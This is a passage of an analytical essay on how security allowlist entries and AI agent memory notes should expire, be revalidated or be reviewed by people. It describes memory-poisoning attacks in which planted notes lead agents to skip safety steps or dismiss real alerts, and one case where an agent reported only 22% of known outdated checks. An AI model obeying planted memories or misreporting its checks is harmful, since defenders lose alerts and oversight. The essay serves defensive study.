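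An allow entry's "last used" date changes only when the filter classifies an item as malicious and the entry overrides that verdict, according to *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries* on Microsoft's blog (SehrishKhan, 2024). In the post's example, an administrator creates an entry on July 1, and the filter classifies the item as malicious until July 29 and as clean from July 30. Microsoft removes the entry on September 12, 45 days after July 29, even if messages still arrive every day, because the entry has made no difference since July 29.

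This is a better test than counting every match, because it removes entries that have no effect. But an allow entry for a sender that the filter still judges malicious can last indefinitely, as long as a message arrives at least every 45 days. Under the earlier rules, the entry would have expired after 90 days. Allow entries exist because the filter can be wrong about a sender, but if it is right, the attacker's own messages keep renewing the entry.

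Administrators should therefore look first at old entries that are still in use. Microsoft planned to make this easier by marking allow entries that it considers malicious. HandsOnTek's *Tenant Allow/Block List* (2023) reproduces the roadmap item.

Infrequent senders have the opposite problem, because an entry allowing their mail can expire before the filter learns to accept it. In *system has learned from the submission / mail is automatically allowed*, underQualifried (2025) asked what an alert about an expired entry meant. A Microsoft employee replied that nothing had used the entry for 45 days, so the filter no longer considered the sender's mail malicious. But an entry also goes unused when no mail arrives. A reader of SehrishKhan's post described a sender who writes on August 1 and next on October 1. The entry would expire on September 15 even though the filter had learned nothing since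 August 1, and the October message could be quarantined.

The same employee said that the 45-day rule is the default for allow entries that administrators create by submitting an item to Microsoft. Administrators can instead choose a fixed expiry of up to 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Manage allows and blocks in the Tenant Allow/Block List*. Until early 2025, they could create most allow entries only through a submission. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Create allow entries directly in the Tenant Allow/Block List* announced that administrators would soon be able to add entries for domains, addresses and links directly, which could increase the number of new entries.

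Allow entries for spoofed senders never expire, so they accumulate unless administrators delete them by hand. A spoofed message shows a sender address that doesn't match its actual source. This is typical of fraud, but it also happens when a company hires another firm to send its newsletter.

Block entries for domains, addresses, links and files expire after 30 days by default. A block can therefore lapse during an attack, while an allow entry that overrules the filter can last for years. The ordinary filter still checks mail after a block lapses, which reduces the risk. Even so, renewing blocks each time they are used and giving allow entries a fixed time limit would be more cautious.

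### The DocuSign complaint

*Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists* (Bennett, 2025) describes an allow entry that expires while it is still needed. Bennett's company regularly uses DocuSign, a service for signing documents online. Criminals also send phishing messages through DocuSign, so the filter quarantines many of the company's DocuSign messages. Bennett releases them and adds an allow entry for docusign.net, but can't set it to last longer than 45 days. "So every 45 days, people stop getting the docusign emails", Bennett writes, and the messages have to be released and the entry added again.

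The reply came from a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum, not from Microsoft staff. He said the filter should learn from the entry within 45 days, and Bennett might need to open a support ticket if it didn't. He also suggested asking DocuSign about other ways to send its notices.

The complaint is puzzling if the entry was set to expire 45 days after last use, because regular messages that the filter classified as malicious should have kept renewing it. The filter may have stopped flagging docusign.net for 45 days, which let the entry expire, and then started blocking the domain again after a new wave of phishing. Because both criminals and honest customers use the service, the filter's classification may keep changing.

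A permanent entry would have spared Bennett the work, but it would also have helped phishing messages from docusign.net get through. Microsoft skips only the filters that concern the allowed item, so a message must still pass other checks, such as those on attachments and links. The underlying problem is that an entry for the whole domain applies equally to the company's contracts and a criminal's, however long it lasts.

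### Greylisting

Email servers have used learned allowlists with expiry dates for more than 20 years. In greylisting, which Evan Harris described in 2003, a server temporarily refuses mail with a combination of sending machine, sender address and recipient that it hasn't seen before. Much spam software never retries, but a normal mail server tries again later, and the receiving server then accepts the message and remembers the combination.

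According to the Linux Documentation Project, Harris proposed that a learned combination expire once the server has not seen it for at least a month, which stops the list from growing without limit but leaves time for monthly bills to renew their entries. A limit of exactly 30 days would be slightly too short for a bill that arrives on the first of each month, because seven of the gaps in a year last 31 days. Any entry for a regular job needs a limit somewhat longer than the longest normal gap between runs.

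*Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), an internet standard, recommends keeping a known sender on record for at least a week after its last message. Records expire because an internet address can change owners, as a re-registered domain does. If they expire too early, honest senders are repeatedly delayed as if they were unknown. A sender who writes at random, about once a week, would stay on the list for only 12 days on average if records expired one week after the last message. Keeping records too long means that a machine that starts sending spam still counts as a known sender.

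Kucherawy and Crocker suggest adding manual exceptions so that honest senders who write too rarely to stay on the list always bypass the check. Expiry on one list can therefore lead administrators to add permanent entries to another, and they would need to monitor both. Kucherawy and Crocker also acknowledge in the standard that a spammer's entry will never expire if the spammer writes often enough, and they recommend combining greylisting with a service that rates senders' reputations.

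Greylisting can tolerate short expiry times because relearning a sender takes little effort. Most sending machines retry automatically, although some wait an hour or more and a few never retry. Harris (2003), in *New proposal for spam blocking*, added that most of the disruption comes in the first few days, before the server has learned its regular senders. Relearning is similarly easy for a security agent that can repeat an investigation automatically, but not for one that needs an analyst's help each time.

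### Santa's learned rules

North Pole Security maintains a version of Santa, a program that began at Google and controls which software may run on Macs. Developers create new programs too often for an administrator to allow each one by hand, so the administrator can mark a compiler, which turns source code into a program, as trusted. Whenever that compiler writes a program, Santa creates a rule that allows it on that computer for six months, according to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*. The documentation doesn't specify whether running the program restarts the six months.

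Santa creates rules this way only if an administrator turns the feature on. North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* warns against trusting build tools too broadly. For example, if Santa always trusted codesign, Apple's tool for digitally signing programs, anyone who could run it on a file could get a six-month rule for that file. An expiry date would offer little protection, because that person could run codesign again when the rule expired. The guide recommends trusting codesign only when a known development program has started it.

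Expiry is also useful because resetting a computer's rules can leave the learned ones in place. Since early 2024, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Santa 2024.4*, a "clean sync" with the central server has removed every rule except those Santa learned from a compiler.

Santa rules that administrators write themselves have a comment field but no expiry field. Santa also ignores the expiry dates on developers' certificates, so a rule that trusts a certificate still works after the certificate expires. With North Pole Security's server product, an administrator can write a rule that allows an application only if its developer signed it within the last 90 days. The permission then lapses without anyone editing the rule, unless the developer keeps updating the application.

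The designs differ in what ends an entry and in whether an administrator has to switch expiry on.

| Entries | What ends them | What restarts the clock | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft allow entries for senders, links and files | 45 days without use | Overruling a "malicious" verdict | On for submitted items |
| Microsoft allow entries for spoofed senders | Manual deletion | Nothing, as there is no clock | No expiry |
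| Microsoft block entries for senders, links and files | 30 days from creation | Nothing | On |
| Greylisting's learned senders | At least a week without mail | Mail from the sender | The standard recommends it |
| Santa's learned rules | Six months | Not specified | On if learning is on |
| MISP indicators | A score below the cut-off | A new sighting | Off |

### Objections to expiry

The most obvious objection to expiry is that it brings false alarms back. How much this matters depends on what happens when a needed entry lapses. A lapsed alert suppression means one more alert, but for Bennett's colleagues a lapse meant missing documents. If a team adds 200 suppressions in the week it installs a new tool and gives them all 30 days, they will all expire in the same week, and a real attack could easily get lost among the returning alerts. Spreading the expiry dates randomly over a few weeks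 would avoid this.

Frequent expiry may also train people to renew entries without looking at them. Bennett describes renewal as a chore, and someone who has renewed the same entry eight times is unlikely to study it the ninth time. If people renew a bad entry with probability *r* each time it expires, it lasts T/(1 − r) on average. With a 30-day expiry and careless reviewers who renew nine out of ten bad entries, that is 300 days. In the running example, this raises the average number of bad entries in force from 0.86 to about 8.6, and the team still has to do all the renewals.

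Another objection to expiry is that it gives an attacker repeated chances to get onto the list. This is a serious problem for tools that create rules from whatever they observe, as the container product does in "Discover" mode. If an administrator ran a three-day learning period once, an intruder's program would have to be running during those three days to be added. If the administrator repeated it every 30 days to replace expired rules, the tool would be learning 10% of the time, and an intruder already inside would only have to wait for the next period. It would be safer to leave the tool in its normal mode and relearn items one at a time, after checking each one.

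The argument is weaker for an agent that investigates each alert. An intruder hidden by a mistaken note has to fool the agent again each time the note expires. If the agent made this mistake 5% of the time and its errors were independent, the chance of two in a row would be one in 400. But the errors probably aren't independent, because the same model would be looking at much the same evidence. In the experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, most of the agent designs dismissed attacks when their searches returned nothing. An agent that repeated the same search a month later would probably dismiss the attack again.

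Failed attempts also need to have consequences for the attacker. An intruder whose program the agent correctly identifies may lose access to the whole network, but someone who plants false memories by emailing documents can send another next month.

### Choosing how long entries should last

One reply to these objections is to give broader entries shorter lives. A rough calculation supports this. Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, λ the average number of times a year that an entry goes stale, and *h* the expected loss per year while a stale entry stays in force. With a life of *T* years, renewals cost c/T a year. An entry that goes stale stays in force for about half of *T* before it expires, so staleness costs about λhT/2 a year. The total is lowest when:

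T = √(2c / (λh))

Suppose that a renewal costs $10 of an analyst's time, an entry has a 10% chance of going stale each year, and a narrow stale entry causes an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The best expiry period is then about 163 days. If an entry is so broad that the expected loss is 100 times larger, the best period is about 16 days. It shrinks only tenfold because shorter periods require more renewals. The calculation assumes that whoever renews an entry always notices when it is stale, so expiry would be less useful with careless reviewers.

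Another reply is to let entries a person has approved last longer than those an agent wrote alone. Approval should make an entry less likely to be wrong or planted, but the entry can still go stale, as the old Exchange exclusions did. Human approval also costs more than an agent's, which raises *c* and favours a longer lifetime. This supports letting approved entries last months instead of weeks, but not making them permanent. The software also needs a reliable record of who approved what, since an agent could store a false claim that an analyst had agreed.

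A team could also limit how many times an entry may be used. If the note about backup.exe expired after 100 matches, it would last a little over three months. An entry that closed 1,000 alerts a day would reach the same limit in under two and a half hours. A use limit automatically makes broad entries expire sooner, whereas renewal on use keeps them active longer.

Renewal on use is safer with an absolute limit, like the 90 days in Microsoft's earlier scheme. In the running example, a 90-day limit would keep the list to at most 129 entries, about 2.6 of them bad, however often entries matched. An attacker who triggered a planted entry every day could not extend it past the limit. But the company with 500 lasting exceptions would have to reconsider each one about four times a year, which is five or six reviews a day.

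## Checking an entry against fresh evidence before it is used

Revalidation means checking an entry against current evidence, usually just before a tool or agent relies on it. An expiry date instead removes an entry because of its age, whether or not anything has changed. To revalidate the note about backup.exe, the agent would have to check each night whether the program running on FS-02 is still the company's backup program. It couldn't tell this from the note's age or from how often the note is used.

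### How GitHub Copilot Memory checks its facts

The best-documented product that works this way is for programmers. GitHub hosts software projects in "repositories", and its Copilot agents write and review code there. Copilot Memory lets the agents store facts about a repository for later sessions. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub says the hard part is making sure that stored facts stay valid as the code changes. It considered a background service that would remove outdated facts, but expected this to be complex and expensive. Instead, the agent checks each fact when it needs it:

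1. While working, an agent notices something useful and stores it with a reason and citations, which are file names and line numbers. In GitHub's example, the fact is that a version number must match in three places, and the citations point to those three lines.
2. When a new session starts, the software adds the repository's most recent facts to the agent's prompt.
3. The prompt tells the agent to read the cited lines before applying a fact. The agent reads them in the current branch, which is the version of the code it is working on.
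4. If the code contradicts the fact, or the cited lines don't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lines support the fact and it is useful, the agent is supposed to store it again with a new timestamp.
5. The software deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. According to *About GitHub Copilot Memory*, GitHub's documentation, this timer "may reset" when Copilot successfully validates and uses the fact.

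This is renewal on use, except that a fact must pass a check before its timer restarts. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* says that memories expire after 28 days and doesn't mention the reset. It also promises that "stale or inaccurate context is never used". The design can't guarantee this, because the check is an instruction in a prompt, and a language model may not follow it.

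Even a careful reading of the cited lines can't confirm every fact. The lines can show that three version numbers match today, but not that they have to match. If a programmer later changes one, the agent must judge whether the fact is out of date or the programmer made a mistake. Similarly, 30 nights of identical activity show what backup.exe usually does, but not that anyone approved it.

Facts can also come from proposed changes that the project's owners rejected, and GitHub relies on the check to filter those out. Only the activity of users with write access to a repository can create facts. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company system that does more of this filtering in advance, and lists gating, curation and trust scores as ways to keep bad memories from becoming guidance for the whole organisation. In *PreAct* (2026), an agent that operates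 a computer reruns a recorded task from a clean state before saving it, and then compares the live screen with its record before each step when it reuses the recording.

### What GitHub tested

GitHub tested Copilot Memory in three ways. First, its engineers put false facts into repositories, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. GitHub reports that in every test case the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the facts, but it doesn't give the number of cases.

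These false facts were relatively easy to reject because nothing in the cited code supported them. GitHub's test doesn't cover the case where an attacker gets a misleading comment or document into the repository and cites that, so that the citation appears to support the false fact.

In the second test, agents filled the memory themselves by working through old tasks. GitHub deliberately included too many facts from abandoned branches, to simulate a badly cluttered memory. Even with this clutter, Copilot's code review gained 3% in precision (the share of its comments that were right) and 4% in recall (the share of real problems it found).

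The third test compared how the agents performed for real users with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on code review comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so both are very unlikely to be due to chance.

But that comparison doesn't show how much the checking contributed, because GitHub had no third group of agents that had memory but didn't check it. Merge rates are also a weak measure of security, since developers can merge a harmful change without noticing.

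GitHub ran all three tests itself, and there doesn't seem to be a published independent test of Copilot Memory. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines malicious instructions in the memory files of two competing products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### Whether agents look at the evidence

Independent experiments on other memory systems suggest agents often don't follow the links they have. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories about a business, each linked to a source record, and let them open only two of the records. One memory was a ban on a certain discount, imposed because the discount had driven customers away. In half of the episodes, a newer record had withdrawn the ban, but agents could see that record only by opening the memory's link.

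In the main run, with six models, agents opened the link about 20% of the time. When the prohibition was out of date and the agents chose which records to open, they still followed it in 116 of 150 episodes. When Nakayashiki used one of the two openings to show them the relevant record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with the current record. The agents could interpret the evidence well enough, but they usually didn't look at it.

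The memory's wording affected how often agents opened the link. When Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition with neutral text, they opened the same link 67% of the time. They seem to have treated a firm statement as settled. "Close its alerts as benign" is also a firm statement, but agents might treat a permission differently from the prohibition tested in the experiment.

When agents could open four records instead of two, they chose the relevant one in 89% of episodes, up from 17%. In a related test where agents could open only two records, a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that limit a possible action raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of each memory's latest source record made little difference.

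A security team could avoid the problem by having ordinary software run the checks. In Tsegai and colleagues' design for triaging alerts, the component that retrieves evidence contains no language model. It carries out structured requests and returns the records without interpreting them. A language model still chooses what to request, so it would be safer to attach to the backup note a fixed list of checks that run every time.

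### Which evidence about backup.exe is independent

An agent can reread code, but it can't observe the past event behind a security alert again. The log line that supported the backup note in March may no longer exist in June, or an attacker may have written it. A saved copy of the line would show what the agent saw in March, but not which program is running now.

The program that the entry excuses must also have no control over the evidence. A useful test is to ask what an intruder with administrator rights on FS-02 could not change.

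| Evidence | What it can confirm | Independent of the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and folder | Very little, since any program can take the name | No |
| The program's own log | That the program reported a backup | No |
| File hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents | That this is the file someone approved | Yes, if the approved hash is stored elsewhere and trusted software computes the new one |
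| Signer | That someone with the vendor's signing key signed the file | Yes, unless the attacker has the key or can falsify the check |
| Owner of the scheduled task | Which account runs the job | No, because the intruder can create or edit tasks on FS-02 |
| Change ticket | That the company planned to install the program | Yes, unless the attacker can also create or edit tickets |
| Network records from another device | Where the copies went | Yes, unless the attacker also controls that device |

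None of these checks is enough alone. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed, but the file may have been malicious when someone approved it. An intruder can also steal data with a genuine backup program by changing its settings to send copies elsewhere, so it makes sense to check the destination along with the hash. The signature must belong to the backup vendor, since the Kaseya attackers' program also had a valid signature. A change ticket is more useful if it includes the approved hash, since otherwise it doesn't identify tonight's file.

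Several pieces of evidence may also depend on the same machine. An intruder who controls FS-02 could falsify the name, the log and the task owner, so an agent that counted them as three independent confirmations would be overconfident.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, tested independent evidence as a defence against false memories. They planted notes saying that an agent had already completed a safety step, such as validating the source of a medical record. A filter that looked for suspicious wording stopped the crude versions. But when the notes were reworded to avoid the filter's signals, agents using GPT-4o skipped the safety step in all 300 trials with the filter and in 295 of 300 without it.

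Rahman and Kim's own defence ignores the note's wording. Trusted code writes a log entry only when a safety step runs. Each entry carries an authentication code, computed with a secret key from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code, so an attacker without the key can't forge an entry. The agent may skip a step only if the log shows that the step ran for the same subject. With this defence, none of the 300 reworded attacks succeeded. The tests used older models, and the method assumes that the attacker can't change the agent's software.

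The log shows that a check ran, but not that its result was right or is still current. In Rahman and Kim's design, any matching event is enough, however old. A security team that adapted the design for the backup note would need to add an age limit, because a hash check from March doesn't cover a file that someone replaced in May.

Ignoring all evidence from untrusted sources would be too strict. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports an experiment with a memory system that ranked such evidence lower. When the true answers also came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of the relevant memories across 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. Much of the evidence against a malicious backup.exe would come from FS-02 itself, so an agent that ignored evidence from that server could miss the attack.

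One compromise would be to let evidence from FS-02 count against the note but not in its favour, since an intruder has little reason to make their own program look suspicious. But they could still fake evidence against legitimate entries, which would bring back many false alerts and might distract the analysts.

### Entries that hide the evidence against them

A check can be circular even if nobody has falsified anything. Suppose the agent revalidates the backup note by asking whether analysts have confirmed any attack on FS-02 since the last check. Because of the note, the agent closed the alerts that could have led analysts to an attack, so the answer is no and the note passes. If passing also restarts an expiry timer, the note could last indefinitely.

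The check therefore shouldn't count anything the agent produced while relying on the entry, including the summary of the 14 alerts on FS-02 that it closed as routine backups. But excluding this circular evidence may leave very little to check, so the tools also need to collect evidence that the entry can't suppress.

The simplest way to check an entry against fresh evidence is to keep detection running silently. GuardDuty does this by archiving suppressed alerts. AWS says Amazon Macie, a service that searches cloud storage for sensitive data, does the same.

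AWS doesn't send suppressed GuardDuty findings to its Security Hub or to EventBridge, the service that passes events to other software, so a security agent that received its alerts through either route wouldn't see them. The agent would need direct access to GuardDuty's archive, where they are stored, to compare the latest finding with the ones from when the analyst approved the suppression. A new destination or a much larger transfer would be a reason to stop relying on the entry.

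Silent detection doesn't work for antivirus exclusions that exist because scanning causes trouble, as with Exchange databases. For these, the tool could scan a copy of the folder on another machine, or ignore the exclusion at random times when the database is idle. Microsoft's quick scan is close to the second option because it checks the Exchange folders regardless of exclusions, but it isn't random.

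Scanning the excluded folder on a random 5% of nights would add relatively little work. If the antivirus product had a 5% chance of scanning the folder each night, it would have about a 79% chance of scanning it at least once in 30 nights, and 95% in 60 nights. This would probably expose malware that stayed in the folder, if the scanner recognised it. But it would have a 95% chance of missing a theft that took a single night. The nights should be unpredictable, because an intruder who knew the schedule could move the files beforehand.

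The same method would work for agent memory. On one alert in 20, the agent could investigate without seeing the backup note, and the software could compare the two verdicts. For a nightly alert, that would take about 18 full investigations a year.

### Binding an entry to content

If someone replaces backup.exe, an entry for its name still matches the new file, but an entry for its hash stops matching immediately, so the software doesn't need another way to detect the replacement.

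Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) tested this approach with coding agents in *EA-Graph*. They generated programs with 96 functions, each of which had passed a check against reference code, and then changed parts of the reference. The agents had to decide which earlier checks still held. Some agents had notes of what had been checked and where, some had hashes of the exact content behind each check, and some had no records.

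Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had a median score of 1.00 out of 1 with hashes, 0.27 with written notes and 0.29 with no records. The written notes were complete and correct but made no detectable difference. With the larger Claude Sonnet 5, agents with hashes scored 1.00 every time, but the others often did too, and the differences were not statistically significant. Hsu and colleagues used only seven programs and ran each combination once.

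The experiment also shows why it matters how much content each hash covers. Hashing whole files would have cast doubt on about 88 of the 96 functions, when the changes affected only about 17. Similarly, if an entry relied on a hash of the whole backup program and the vendor released an update every month, the entry would fail 12 times a year even if nothing relevant had changed. An entry based on the vendor's signature and the destination of the copies would survive updates, but it would also cover any other program that the vendor signed.

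The agents could also answer "unprovable" when the reference had changed but the new version was unavailable. Security agents need this option too, because logs expire and ticket systems fail. If missing evidence counted as a pass, an intruder could protect a planted entry by deleting logs. If the evidence for the backup note is missing, the agent should stop using the note to close alerts, but it doesn't need to stop the backup.

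In one session, the memory system correctly listed every outdated check, but the agent found reasons to dismiss most of them and reported only 22%. Ordinary software should therefore block a note when its check fails and send the alert for investigation, so the agent can't decide to use the note anyway.

### When a check is worth its cost

The right amount of checking depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 60-day-old shipping address. An agent might reasonably send printed documents there without checking the address, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

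Their method compares the expected costs of acting, checking and declining to act. For the backup note, declining would mean ignoring the note and investigating the alert in full. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the note is false. A quick check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a full investigation costs $10 and is always right. If *L* is the loss from closing a real attack, the expected costs are:

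- closing the alert on the note alone: 0.02*L*
- running the quick check, and investigating fully if the note fails: $2.16 + 0.002*L*
- investigating fully from the start: $10

The $2.16 is the price of the check plus 11.6% of the price of a full investigation, since 11.6% is the chance of needing one. With these numbers, the agent should rely on the note if *L* is below $120, run the quick check if *L* is between $120 and $3,920, and investigate fully if *L* is higher. Above $3,920, the quick check isn't reliable enough to justify closing the alert, so there is no point in running it.

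Wang and colleagues tested their method on 640 simulated tasks, each with three sets of randomly generated check results. An agent that never checked its memories had a harmful-action rate of 66.7%. Checking everything reduced this to 23.7%. The remaining harmful actions probably occurred because some facts couldn't be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. The researchers' method had a rate of 0% and cost about a third less than a fixed policy that also reached 0%, but it let only 44% of actions proceed. In a security operations centre, the other 56% would go to analysts or a slower investigation.

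### Errors over repeated checks

Suppose each check catches 80% of bad entries, and the checks' errors are independent. After three checks, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the bad entries remain. If the software checks an entry before every use, a bad entry gets used an average of 0.25 times before the software removes it.

Errors in repeated checks are often not independent. If an attacker controls the evidence, a planted entry that passes once will probably pass every time. If this applies to one bad entry in ten, about 10.7% of bad entries survive three checks, and 10% survive any number of them. Repeating the same check doesn't remove these entries, but a check that uses evidence from another machine might.

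Checks also remove good entries by mistake. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of the good entries, about 36% of them (0.95²⁰) remain after 20 checks, which takes less than three weeks if the agent checks every night. Most rejections on a typical list would also be mistakes. If 2% of entries are bad and a check catches 80% of those, the first check correctly rejects 1.6% of all entries and wrongly rejects 4.9%, so about three in four rejected entries are good.

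The software could therefore run a second check, using different evidence, before it deletes an entry. If it deleted only entries that failed both checks, and the checks' errors were independent, about 95% of good entries would remain after 20 rounds. But each round would catch only 64% of bad entries instead of 80%, and 4.7% of them would survive three rounds. To avoid that loss, the agent could stop relying on an entry as soon as it failed one check and delete it only if it also failed the second.

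In the running example, if the software checked every entry once a week and caught 80% of the bad ones each time, the list would contain 0.25 bad entries on average, compared with 0.86 under a fixed 30-day expiry. But if an attacker controlled the evidence for one bad entry in ten, about one such entry a year would pass every check and stay on the list. If every entry also expired after 90 days, whatever the checks found, the list would contain about 0.26 of these entries on average, however long the agent kept working.

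## Periodic review by people

An attacker who controls the evidence for an entry can get it through the same automated check every time. A person can look beyond that evidence, for example by phoning the engineer who runs the backups on FS-02. In recertification, a responsible person periodically confirms or removes each entry. There is little research on recertifying security exceptions, but companies have long recertified employees' access rights to systems. An access right resembles an allowlist entry because it permits something until somebody withdraws it, so studies of access reviews are the closest evidence.

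### Owner, interval, evidence and default

Each entry needs an owner who is accountable for it. The backup note has no obvious owner, because an agent wrote it and it has no author field. The security team could assign it to the engineer responsible for FS-02, who would know whether the company still uses backup.exe. But that engineer may not know which attacks the closed alerts could have revealed.

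The team also has to choose when to hold reviews. According to the analyst firm KuppingerCole, access reviews typically happen periodically, for example twice a year, or after an event such as a reorganisation, a change of job or a security incident.

The reviewer then needs enough information to judge the entry. If her screen shows only "backup.exe on FS-02: close alerts as benign", she can do little but guess. If it also shows the original reason and a few of the alerts that the agent closed, she might notice that the program has started sending copies somewhere new. An exclusion that an attacker has hidden from administrators may never appear on her screen.

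The team needs a rule for entries that nobody has reviewed by the deadline. Keeping them by default lets an owner extend an entry by ignoring the review email, while removing them by default makes the review work like an expiry date that a person can postpone.

### What PCI DSS, NIST and OWASP ask for

The clearest duty to review exceptions applies to firewalls at organisations that handle payment cards. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires these organisations to review the configurations of firewalls and similar controls at least once every six months. Assessors read the review records and interview staff. They also examine the configurations themselves to verify that staff have removed or updated anything that no longer has a business justification.

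The standard also requires a list of all permitted services, protocols and ports, with a justification and an approval for each. Its guidance recommends that the approver be independent of whoever manages the configuration. It allows automated reviews and recommends that staff escalate any rule they are unsure about. Service providers have a further check every three months, but according to guidance that Securitm reproduces, this only confirms that the six-monthly reviews are taking place.

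Comparing a firewall with its list of approved rules should expose a rule that an attacker added. It is less likely to expose a stale rule, because that rule has an approval and a justification on file. To find a stale rule, the reviewer has to check whether its justification is still true.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, includes controls on disabling accounts and reviewing users' privileges. It also requires an organisation to review and update its software allowlist at an "organization-defined frequency", according to the copy in Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Least Functionality*, so an organisation could choose a very long interval. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets the frequency at "at least quarterly or when there is a change", according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software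 — Allow-by-exception (M)(H)*.

No rule seems to require periodic review of agent memories yet. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that item describes the core problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends checking what agents write to memory, letting unverified entries decay, and having a person review "high-risk recalls". That person would check a risky memory just before an agent uses it, rather than go through the stored entries at regular intervals.

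A company that takes card payments may therefore have to review a firewall rule twice a year, but not the note an agent uses to close every alert about the same connection.

### How reviewers decide in practice

*Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) describes a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers for 71,464 decisions on access rights. They kept 93.9% of the rights, removed 1.2%, and gave no answer on 4.8%.

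A low removal rate doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, since a company that reviews its rights every quarter may have few bad ones left. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports ten specialists' estimates of what share of access rights in medium and large organisations is excessive. The average was 22.8%. If that were true of this company, its reviewers would have removed only about 5% of the excessive rights. But the estimate was a general impression, and most of the specialists were consultants.

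Firmer evidence that some approvals were wrong comes from Groll and his co-workers, who built software to find suspicious approvals and tried it on 36,181 of the decisions. It flagged 33 approvals, and experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. In one case, a system administrator had approved access for two employees who had already left the company. Their manager knew they had left and had marked their other rights for removal, but nobody had told the administrator. The software was set to flag only the approvals most likely to be mistakes, so the total number of wrong approvals is unknown.

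Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which access rights were excessive. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of an invented marketing department and asked each to judge 160 access rights, half of them excessive. On average, participants removed about three-quarters of the excessive rights and a little over a tenth of the legitimate ones. They probably did much better than the company's reviewers, but they had all the necessary information on one page and nobody would actually lose access.

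Even so, participants leaned towards approval. The group whose screen had no preselected answers kept 57.8% of the rights, although only 50% were legitimate. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people prefer to leave things as they are. Fear of blame would add to this in a real company, as it does with firewall rules.

The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. Those who spent longer weren't noticeably more accurate overall, but the six who finished within six minutes did clearly worse. One participant approved everything and another rejected everything, each keeping the preselected answer.

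Baumer and one of his colleagues work for Nexis, which sells access-review software, and the experiment used Nexis's product. Groll also had colleagues at Nexis. Their results reflect poorly on access reviews, but Nexis has an interest in showing that reviews need better tools.

Better tools may help with speed more than with accuracy. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed practitioners, who described problems with the number of decisions, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The researchers then designed an interface, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* reports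 430 participants for what appears to be the same comparison.

### A review every 180 days

In the running example, suppose that people review the whole list every 180 days and catch 30% of the bad entries each time. A bad entry waits 90 days on average for its first review. It takes 3.33 reviews on average to catch it, so it then survives another 2.33 intervals of 180 days, or 420 days. Its average life is therefore 510 days. In general, if *T* is the interval and *p* the share of bad entries that each review catches:

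mean life = T × (1/p − 1/2)

If one new bad entry is added every five weeks, the number in force eventually levels off at about 15. The table compares other catch rates. The 5% rate comes from the rough estimate for Groll's company, and the 76% rate comes from the students.

| Bad entries caught at each review | Mean life of a bad entry | Bad entries in force |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 9.6 years | About 100 |
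| 30% | 510 days | About 15 |
| 76% | About 147 days | About 4.2 |
| 100% | 90 days | About 2.6 |

Reviewing entries every 180 days would leave more bad entries in force than a fixed 30-day expiry, even if the reviewers made no mistakes, because the reviews are too infrequent. The 30-day expiry keeps the average at 0.86 bad entries. Review does keep good entries on the list, so nobody has to recreate them each month.

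The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a bad entry. As with repeated automated checks, this may not be true, especially if the reviewer can see that a colleague approved the entry last time.

After two years without removals, the list contains 1,040 entries. At five minutes each, a review takes about 87 hours, or more than two working weeks, and the team has to repeat it six months later, when the list has about 250 more entries. At the students' pace, the first review would take less than two and a half hours. A busy team will be tempted to work at closer to the students' pace, and the review records might look the same either way.

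Reviewers will also remove good entries. Only about 21 of the 1,040 entries are bad. If reviewers performed as the students did, they would remove about 16 bad entries and more than 110 good ones, so about seven in eight removals would be mistakes. Real reviewers would probably remove fewer, because they would expect most entries to be good. Mistakenly removing even one exclusion that protects an Exchange database could be serious.

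### When nobody answers

Whether unanswered entries stay or lapse by default has a limited effect when owners usually respond, because most bad entries that survive a review have been approved by someone. Suppose owners ignore 5% of review requests, close to the share in Groll's data, and catch 30% of bad entries when they do answer. A bad entry then lasts about 542 days on average if unanswered entries stay, and about 447 days if they lapse.

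If an entry's owner has left and nobody has taken over, whether the entry stays on the list depends on the company's default for unanswered entries. If the default is to keep them, the entry will stay however many reviews take place.

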